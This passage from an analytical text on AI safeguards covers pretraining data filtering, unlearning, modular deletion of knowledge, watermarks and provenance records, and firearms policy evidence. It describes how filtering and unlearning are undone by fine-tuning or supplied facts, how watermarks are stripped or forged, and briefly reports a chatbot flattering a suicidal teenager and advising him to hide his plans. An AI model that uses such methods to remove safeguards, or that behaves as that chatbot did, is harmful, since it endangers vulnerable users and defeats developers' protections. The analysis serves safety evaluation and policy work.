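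The filter had two stages. First, a language model read 15,231 scientific papers on worrying subjects and picked out 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to keep. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. Every version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

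In a test, the keyword list flagged 98% of the documents on the worrying subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects. Over a third of the test documents were on them, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary web text, so most of what the strict filter dropped was probably harmless. This is the base-rate problem again, but with much lower stakes, because the developer loses only a little training data when a document is wrongly dropped, while a user who is wrongly reported may get a visit from the police.

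O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

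| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, plus the classifier in the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the first test, the filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because some questions still rewarded test-taking tricks. On the second, they did about as well as guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. Neither biology test measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which takes laboratory skill as well as factual knowledge.

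### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) from papers on the forbidden subjects, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid that protection, but it gave the filtered models no knowledge of dangerous biology. Businesses often fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

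*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of 10,000 steps would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect finding the right text to be harder, since the dataset and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require scarcer experts. But only the first attacker has to pay, because others can download the altered model.

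An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied facts. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can find twenty papers by itself and work out how they fit together, because the user may not be able to do the same.

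Kyle O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution.

### Later experiments

Filtering training data seems to remove more capability from larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute, and did more damage to knowledge of ordinary biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

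The model trained on data with medical tokens filtered out still answered health questions, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A developer who removes knowledge therefore still has to teach the model to decline. This was easier with the filtered model, which declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one after the same refusal training.

Estimates of how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning vary, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* is not a general rule. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge after removing tokens as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after removing whole documents, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and found a ratio of about seven.

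Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same skill could help someone design a more dangerous virus. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and restored nearly all of the lost performance, for at most $80 of computing even for the largest model. Most of these sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of text that O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

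### Which developers filter

Most leading AI companies filter their training data in at least basic ways, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues also name Anthropic. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered the training data for its open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). The developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out genetic or protein data from many viruses.

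Companies seldom say how well their filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the general-purpose developers that mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

In an experiment published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other subjects. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Someone judging a developer's safeguards should ask for figures like these, because a developer can truthfully say "we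 filter our training data" even if the filter removes almost none of the dangerous capability.

### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from the finished model. In one common method, the developer feeds the model hazardous text and adjusts its parameters until its internal activity on that text resembles random noise. The developer also trains it to process harmless text as before.

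This mostly hides the knowledge rather than removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous capabilities in a model treated this way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which retraining recovered over 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried another method, training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

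For an open-weight model, unlearning is about as weak a safeguard as refusal training. It may still be worth having on a company's own servers, where users can't alter the parameters unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service. There it provides a second barrier against users whose prompts get past the model's refusal training.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022. Three months later it released version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornography. An image model can combine concepts it has only seen separately, so one that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able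 to produce abusive images of children without ever having seen one. Removing either kind of image from the training data prevents this, and Stability AI removed the sexual images, which fewer people would miss.

Many users protested anyway. Some were angry about a different change, which made it harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities. Others objected to the loss of nudity. The Decoder reported that a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community for sexual AI images, argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. This is the neutrality thesis again, and it still doesn't rule out preventing misuse that the maker can foresee.

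Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. Creative Bloq quoted a user who told others not to panic because fake nudes of celebrities would soon be possible again. Anyone who had downloaded the August version could also keep using it instead of retraining version 2.0, so the filter could affect only people who were willing to use the new model unmodified.

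The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, so they have to filter the training data before the first release or accept that the capability is already public. A filter against nudity is far easier to reverse than one against virus enhancement, because anyone can collect nude pictures in an afternoon, while text on how to enhance a virus is scarce and takes an expert to recognise.

### Withdrawing a feature from one group

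Character.AI ran a service on which people chatted with invented characters. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until the ban took effect on 25 November, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit further. It offered them tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters instead (Neowin, *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*).

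Filtering the training data would not have achieved this. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which are found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A chatbot that draws a lonely teenager into months of conversation has a harmful tendency, and there may be no dangerous fact to remove from its training data and no single message that a filter should have caught. Ending the chats removes the setting in which the harm develops, so the company doesn't have to identify the harmful conversations.

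Because adults kept the feature, however, the safeguard depends on sorting users by age. Character.AI built its own model to estimate ages and combined it with outside services. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the announcement also raised questions about how age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Teenagers can regain access by passing as adults, or they can switch to another company's chatbot.

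After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI chose the narrower remedy of letting teenagers keep chatting while trying to improve the model's responses. This preserves access for the many who use a chatbot harmlessly, but it works only if the model responds well throughout long conversations with distressed users, which OpenAI had admitted was a weakness. Withdrawing chat from teenagers is cruder but depends much less on how well the model responds. It seems the better choice, at least until a company can show that its chatbot handles such conversations safely.

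### Knowledge that serves defence and attack

Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has good uses. A virologist may need the same facts to make a vaccine that an attacker needs to make a pathogen more dangerous. In computer security, the overlap is almost complete, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A model that couldn't find flaws would be useless to the people who defend hospitals and banks, while attackers could look for another model.

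Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) warns that unlearning may harm related knowledge, and proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training text so that the model learns both what they contain and that they are hazardous. Marking preserves the knowledge for honest users, but also for anyone who gets past the model's refusals.

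Roland and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, have tested a way to avoid training a separate model for each group. They add small modules to every layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module from the public's version and keep it in the laboratory's. With four subjects, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model, each with a different combination of modules.

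In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. It worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data by subject. In that case, filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for models with deleted modules. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, but much of what the model learns from them seems to be stored in the module.

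Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. For example, deep knowledge of programming probably includes a good deal about breaking programs, whatever a model's developer leaves out.

For now, Anthropic mostly controls who can use such abilities. It experimented with selectively reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. But in June 2026 it released a much stronger model, Fable 5, which hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model that can't complete the riskiest ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some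 of the safeguards lifted. Users can't argue the weaker model into completing the riskiest requests because it lacks the ability. But the system still has to recognise which requests to hand over, so it shares the main weakness of refusals.

A filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies. This is a weakness of filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of it by connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only.

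Removing an ability from a company's best model also does less good if people can get it elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. Unless the developers of open models remove the ability too, one company's restraint delays its spread by only about that long. Defenders can use the delay, for example to repair software before attackers get an equally good model, but only if they have the ability themselves. This is a strong reason to prefer vetted access over removal in computer security.

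### Choosing when to remove

Removal makes most sense for knowledge that is rare, precise and useful to few people, and that could do enormous harm in a single use. Methods for making a virus more dangerous fit this description well. They appear in a small share of documents, hardly any chatbot users need them, and the specialists who do can apply for access. One successful attack could kill a great many people, so filtering is worth the modest effort even if it stops only unskilled attackers. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers can't ban or monitor users, although it won't stop a skilled attacker who has the missing data.

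Fraud is hard to prevent by removing a capability, because a chatbot needs only ordinary writing skill to produce a fake bank letter. Propaganda and harassment also draw on ordinary language. Monitoring and bans are more useful against these harms.

Self-harm falls in between. A developer could filter out detailed information about methods, which would have removed one of the things Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT gave their son. Filtering would not have changed the flattery or the advice to hide his plans, and it might also make a model worse at detecting danger. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A model trained without text about self-harm might recognise the subject but miss the difference between a question from a student and one from someone who is suicidal.

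## Watermarks and records of origin

A watermark only helps people find out where harmful content came from and does not make the content less harmful, whereas removing a capability stops the model from producing it.

### How a text watermark works

The easiest method to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and then picking one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to come up. (Strictly, it picks tokens.) The watermark changes how the model makes each pick:

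1. Software puts the previous word through a secret formula, which produces a number that looks random.
2. The number decides which half of the vocabulary counts as preferred for this pick.
3. The software raises the score of every preferred word by a fixed amount, and the model picks as usual.

In one test, the boost multiplied the odds of a preferred word by about 7.4. If "cold" and "chilly" were equally likely and only "chilly" was preferred, the model would choose "chilly" 88% of the time. After "Barack", where "Obama" might be 99.9% likely, the model would still write "Obama" more than 99% of the time even if every alternative were preferred. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where the wording hardly matters. Readers don't notice it because the preferred half changes with every word.

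The detector needs the secret formula but not the model. It works out which words were preferred at each point and counts how many of them the text contains. A person who doesn't know the formula will use preferred words about half the time, so a text of 200 words should contain about 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far such counts usually stray from the average, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 preferred words, the text is

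(130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which is about 128 preferred words in 200. Ordinary text passes it about 3 times in 100,000. In their test, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens, and most of those it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. In a text of 60 words, 39 preferred words would be the same 65%, but only 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and about one in a hundred ordinary texts would score at least as high. If universities ran ten million honest essays through the detector, it would flag about 300 of them even at the strict threshold.

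Companies now use this kind of watermark in their products. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It uses a secret key and the preceding few words to replace the random number that would otherwise determine each word, rather than boosting half the vocabulary. When Google tried the method on some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses showed no significant difference. The watermark is weak in code, factual passages and text that Claude has only proofread. Claude's translations do carry it, so a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it could appear to have cheated.

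Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company is marking its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A published test found nothing in any of ten set-ups, although Anthropic said the model was marked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the planned analysis was inconclusive, partly because the model had refused many of the requests. A firm answer requires the company's own detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, access is limited to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some business customers.

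### Marks and signed records on images

Google's image watermark, SynthID, changes an image's pixels. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that one neural network alters a finished picture too slightly for people to see, and a second learns to recognise the alteration. Google trains both on images it has cropped, compressed or otherwise changed, so that the watermark survives ordinary handling.

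Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 images to test a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners. They applied 30 everyday edits, such as rotations, filters and added text. The detector identified 99.98% of the marked images, compared with 90.6% for the best competitor. With every edit at its harshest setting, it identified 99.7%. These are Google's results for its own product, and the edits were not attempts to defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible. They also set the detector to raise a false alarm on one unmarked image in a thousand. A platform that scanned a billion real photographs at that rate would wrongly flag a million, so it would need a stricter setting.

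The main alternative to a watermark is a signed record attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for these records. Software that creates or edits a picture records where it came from and what was done to it, then signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can check who issued the record and whether it has been altered. Cameras can sign records too. According to InfoQ (2026), Google is extending the system to photos from several Pixel phones to certify that AI did not generate them. A watermark that only AI tools add can't certify a real photograph this way.

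OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both watermarks and signed records because a signed record holds more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose.

| | Signed record (C2PA) | Image watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file exactly | Survives | Survives |
| Someone resizes it or changes the format | Often lost | Usually survives |
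| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone uploads it to a website | Depends on whether the site keeps the record | Usually survives |
| What a checker can learn | Who issued the record, and often when and how the file was made or edited | Usually just which company's tool was involved |

If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither signal, it doesn't report that the image is free of AI, because both signals can disappear and many AI tools add neither.

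### Which harms a mark can prevent

Marks help most when the harm comes from people believing something false. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread online while he was largely out of public view. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found Google's watermark in it on 8 July. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that by then people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms. That would have destroyed a signed record. Once the picture was exposed, it was much less able to mislead people who heard about the finding, but others could still be fooled.

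Fact-checkers sometimes have evidence other than a watermark. When the White House posted a photo in January 2026 that had been doctored to show a woman crying, The Intercept (2026) had an earlier copy in which she was not crying. A watermark is more useful for a picture like McConnell's, which had no original to compare it with.

A mark could also deter misuse if it helped police find whoever made the content, the idea behind guns that stamp identifying marks on cartridge cases. The SynthID version that Gowal and colleagues tested can hide 136 bits in an image, far more than a company would need to give every user a number. But such a number could also expose a satirist or a dissident. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user. An investigator could at most use it to identify the company, which may be able to find the account if it has kept a record of what users generated.

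Labels and tracing do little for a victim of nudification. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it round their school, it humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. A label might help by stopping some of them from thinking she had posed for it, but they have still seen it. Tracing might help her if she doesn't know who made the image, but it can't undo the humiliation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans nudification tools from 2 December 2026, calls such images "sexual violence and abuse". Its examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching models to refuse, using filters, and detecting abuse, but not watermarks or labels, which seems right because the remedy has to come before the image exists.

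A watermark would not expose the fraudulent bank notice either, because real banks also use chatbots and the notice is probably too short to carry a reliable watermark.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives separate duties to the companies that provide AI systems and to the organisations that use them:

- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them.
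- Organisations that publish deepfakes must visibly label them. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Regulation 2026/1744 gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before August, so the marking duty now covers old systems as well as new ones. Under Article 99 of the Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The European Commission says these duties address "risks of deception and manipulation", which are the harms that marks are best suited to.

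The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Its signatories agree to put a signed record and a hidden watermark on images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. Signatories must also offer a free detector, but they can limit who uses it on plain text because an unreliable result could mislead people.

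Signing is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. As of September, xAI and Midjourney were not among them. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

The law can also affect people outside Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI has announced text marking only for the EU.

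California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI content that could mislead the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label, so the duty doesn't rest on AI developers alone.

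### From a hidden mark to a visible warning

Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025, and on more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. PPC Land reports that people had used Google's Gemini app to check for the watermark 50 million times by then, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Most people who see a marked image will never check it, so they depend on the platform to read the mark and show a label.

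Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In autumn 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in spring 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Some of the fault lay with the generators, since Meta's own tool did not seem to attach signed records. The results also varied with the device Indicator used to upload a file.

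Detectors were also often missing or unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies large enough to fall under California's law. Seven had no dedicated public detector that the testers could find. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Even a good detector can mislead people if the company presents the results badly. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up the results for different images within one chat. Google said it had fixed the fault by 16 July.

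A mark that survives 99.98% of the time can therefore do little good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of deceptive images come from tools that add marks, 99% of the marks survive, platforms label half of the marked images, and half of viewers notice and believe the labels. The labels would then correct 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 17%, of the false impressions. Raising the survival rate to 100% would barely change that figure, but labelling every marked image would double it. A developer that wants its marks to prevent harm should probably spend less on making them more durable and more on getting platforms to read them and label the images.

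Partial labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI images may take a picture without one for a real photograph. They may also take a real photograph for an AI image if someone forges a mark on it to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues treat forging marks and removing them as an attacker's two main aims.

### Tools that add no mark

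Watermarks and records of origin can be lost by accident or removed deliberately. Heavy rewriting removes a text watermark, and an ordinary upload may strip a signed record from a file. People who plan to deceive can also choose a tool that adds neither, which is a form of displacement.

Developers of open-weight models can build watermarking into the software they release with the model, but people who run the model on their own computers can easily alter that software to remove it. A mark trained into the model's parameters would be harder to remove. In April 2026, WITNESS (2026) proposed that developers mark open models during training, that people who adapt the models preserve the marks where they can, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute have them.

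The final Code requires much less. It encourages model developers to build in watermarks but does not oblige them to, because the legal duty falls on providers of finished AI systems. Signatories normally have to forbid users to remove signed records, but for open-source models they need only say in the documentation that keeping the records is good practice. Many nudification tools are built on open models, so a victim trying to trace an image would often find no mark in it.

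Marking images is still worthwhile for a company that runs its own image generator. It hardly inconveniences honest users, unlike a refusal or a ban, and many people who spread false pictures didn't make them and don't know the pictures are marked. But a developer shouldn't count on marking to protect against abusive images, or against a propagandist who can run an open model at home.

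## Firearms: what evidence on shooters and on guns shows

Lawmakers and gun makers argued about versions of these safeguards long before chatbots existed, and the slogan Pitt defended comes from that argument. Guns kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and the 50 states have different gun laws, so researchers have far better data on controlling users and products than anyone has for AI.

| Gun measure | How it works | Nearest AI safeguard |
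|---|---|---|
| Background checks | A dealer checks the buyer's record and turns away people whom the law bars from owning a gun | Usage policies, bans and vetted access |
| Personalised guns | The gun fires only for an authorised person, for instance after reading a fingerprint | Identity checks and, loosely, refusals |
| Design changes | The maker alters the gun so that it can't do something, such as fire automatically | Capability removal |
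| Cartridge marking | The gun stamps a code on each cartridge case so that police can trace it | Watermarks |

A personalised gun would be useless to a thief or a child, but it would fire for its owner whatever he meant to do. In contrast, a model trained to refuse does so based on the request rather than the person making it.

Few people own personalised guns, and California's 2007 cartridge-marking law mostly led manufacturers to stop introducing new pistol models in the state, so nobody knows whether personalised guns or cartridge marking reduces shootings. The evidence on who gets guns and how deadly the guns are is much better.

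### Whether the weapon matters apart from the shooter

In 1968 the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared attacks reported to the Chicago police and found that those with guns were about five times as likely to kill as those with knives. This difference could arise because people who want to kill choose guns, so in 1972 he compared shootings by the gun's calibre, roughly the width of its bullet. He found that victims were more likely to die when the calibre was larger.

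Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the second comparison with Boston police files from 2010 to 2014. They used nearly all the gun homicides and a random sample of people who survived a shooting. Police had identified the calibre in 367 of these cases.

| Calibre | Survived | Died | Share who died | Adjusted odds of death, compared with small calibre |
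|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38 | 23 | 38% | 1 |
| Medium | 113 | 100 | 47% | 2.3 times |
| Large | 33 | 60 | 65% | 4.5 times |

The sample leaves out most survivors, so the shares are much higher than the actual death rate of about one in six victims. The last column adjusts for the victim's age, sex, race and criminal record, the neighbourhood, and whether the shooting happened indoors. Using these odds, Braga and Cook estimated that Boston would have had 39.5% fewer gun homicides if every medium and large gun had been a small one and nothing else had changed.

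That figure may be somewhat too high. Calculated directly from the counts, the odds of death for medium- and large-calibre guns are only 1.5 and 3.0 times those for small ones. Braga and Cook found hardly any link between calibre and the factors they adjusted for, so the adjustment should not have changed the odds so much. If one instead corrects for the missing survivors and applies the small-calibre death rate to everyone shot, homicides fall by about a third. That would still be a very large effect, given that shooters' intentions would stay the same.

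Braga and Cook found no significant link between a gun's calibre and the motive, the number of shots, or the number and location of the wounds. They therefore found no sign that determined killers bring bigger guns, as someone who thinks intent decides who dies might argue. What the shooter did still mattered, since 65% of those who died had more than one wound, compared with 27% of survivors. Police files can't record determination itself, and 367 cases are too few to rule out a modest link. In Reuters' *High caliber guns more deadly* (2018), Braga said that "people do kill people and their intent matters", but that the type of weapon also matters greatly.

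The other objection is that attackers without guns would kill by other means. Braga and Cook cite a survey in which RAND, a research organisation, asked gun-policy experts what share of the gun homicides prevented by a law would be committed with another weapon instead. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. If a law prevented 1,000 gun homicides, the first group would expect it to save 100 lives and the second 800. Zimring's ratio gives the lower figure, because if every attacker switched to a knife and knives killed a fifth as often, 20% of the deaths would remain. The true figure is probably higher, since some people who now choose guns would try harder to kill than the average knife attacker.

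A restriction can also push people towards a more dangerous product. Kleck (1986), in *Evidence that 'Saturday Night Specials' Not Very Important for Crime*, argued that banning small, cheap handguns would do little to reduce crime and might backfire. Those guns were of small calibre, and Braga and Cook's results suggest that more victims would die if robbers replaced them with larger-calibre pistols. Researchers at Chicago Booth, a business school, used a survey of 22,500 Americans to predict that a ban on assault weapons would lead enthusiasts to buy more handguns, which are more often involved in crime.

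### What a focus on criminals leaves out

Suicides made up 58% of the 46,728 US gun deaths in 2023, and homicides 38%. Total gun deaths fell in 2024 for the third year in a row, according to Gramlich's *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (2026). Worthy Christian News' *U.S. Gun Deaths Decline, But Firearm Suicides Reach Record High* (2026) attributes the fall to a sharp drop in homicides and reports that gun suicides reached a record, so suicides' share of gun deaths must have grown. Gun suicides rose again in 2025 and made up 57% of all suicides, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Applying that share to the 48,824 suicides that Ruder's *Suicide rises to 10th-leading cause of death in 2024* (2026) reports for 2024 gives an estimate of about 28,000 gun suicides in 2025.

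A policy that stopped every murderer and did nothing else would therefore leave about six in ten gun deaths. It would also fail to prevent accidents, such as those that happen when a child finds a loaded pistol. An AI developer that looks only for criminals could similarly overlook users like Adam Raine.

Counting guns doesn't settle the matter either. TIME's *Americans Are Buying More Guns. Gun Violence Is Falling. What's Going On?* (2026) reports that estimated sales have risen while shooting deaths have fallen. This counts against the idea that violence follows sales, but the danger a gun adds also depends on who buys it. A first pistol in the home of someone who is depressed may add a lot, while a tenth rifle in a collector's safe adds little. TIME considers who is buying, which nobody tracks, more important than how many guns they buy.

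### Whether people denied a gun use other means

State suicide counts suggest that suicidal people without guns do not always use another method. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Matter* compares the 15 states with the highest gun ownership and the six with the lowest from 2000 to 2002. The two groups had almost equal populations, of 39 and 40 million. The high-gun states had 9,749 gun suicides and the low-gun states had 2,606, a difference of about 7,100. The low-gun states had 386 more suicides by other methods, too few to make up that difference.

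States differ in many ways besides guns, and states with high gun ownership, such as Wyoming and Alaska, are also sparsely populated. RAND (2026) found that household gun ownership statistically accounts for 60% of the variation in state suicide rates, more than any other factor it examined. But suicide rates in Alaska and Colorado are considerably higher than in other states with similar ownership.

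Sudden changes in access provide a better test. Switzerland cut its army from about 400,000 to 200,000 people in 2003, so many fewer young men had a gun. *Beyond Legislative Lethal Means Restriction Approaches to Suicide Prevention* reports that gun suicides then fell by 2.64 per 100,000 among men aged 18 to 43. Some men used other means, but total suicides still fell. In Israel, the army began requiring soldiers to lock up their guns when they went on leave. *The Prevention of Suicide in Older Military Veterans* reports that the soldiers' suicide rate fell by nearly half between 2006 and 2014. The storage rule was one part of a prevention programme, so the whole drop can't be attributed to it.

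Canadian studies are less encouraging. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* lists several in which gun suicides fell after new laws but men turned to other methods. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, which covers 1981 to 2016, found that the 1991 law had no benefit for male suicide. It compared the trend in gun suicides with the trend in suicides by another method. Gun suicides fell about 1.3% a year faster by that comparison, but the uncertainty ranged from 3% faster to 0.5% slower. This is a null result, though it does not rule out a small benefit.

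*The Relationship Between Firearm Availability and Suicide* concludes that the research is consistent with the claim that guns raise the risk of suicide but can't yet rule out other explanations. It still considers the logical arguments strong enough for policymakers to act on. A suicidal crisis can pass quickly, and people are more likely to survive an attempt made without a gun. On this evidence, suicides by other methods seem unlikely to fully offset a fall in gun suicides, but the size of the offset probably depends on the law and the country.

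### Laws aimed at people and laws aimed at guns

RAND published the fifth and final edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, in January 2026. It draws on 207 studies of 18 types of law. RAND rates the evidence for each effect as supportive, moderate, limited or inconclusive. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, notes that few effects are rated above "inconclusive". The table shows most of the effects that are, as summarised by Napoletano (2026) in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*.

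| Law | What it controls | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe storage around children | How owners keep guns | Supportive | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Who can buy | Supportive | Fewer gun suicides among young people |
| Stand-your-ground laws | When people may use deadly force | Supportive | More homicides |
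| Easier permits to carry a hidden gun | Who can carry | Supportive | More homicides and violent crime |
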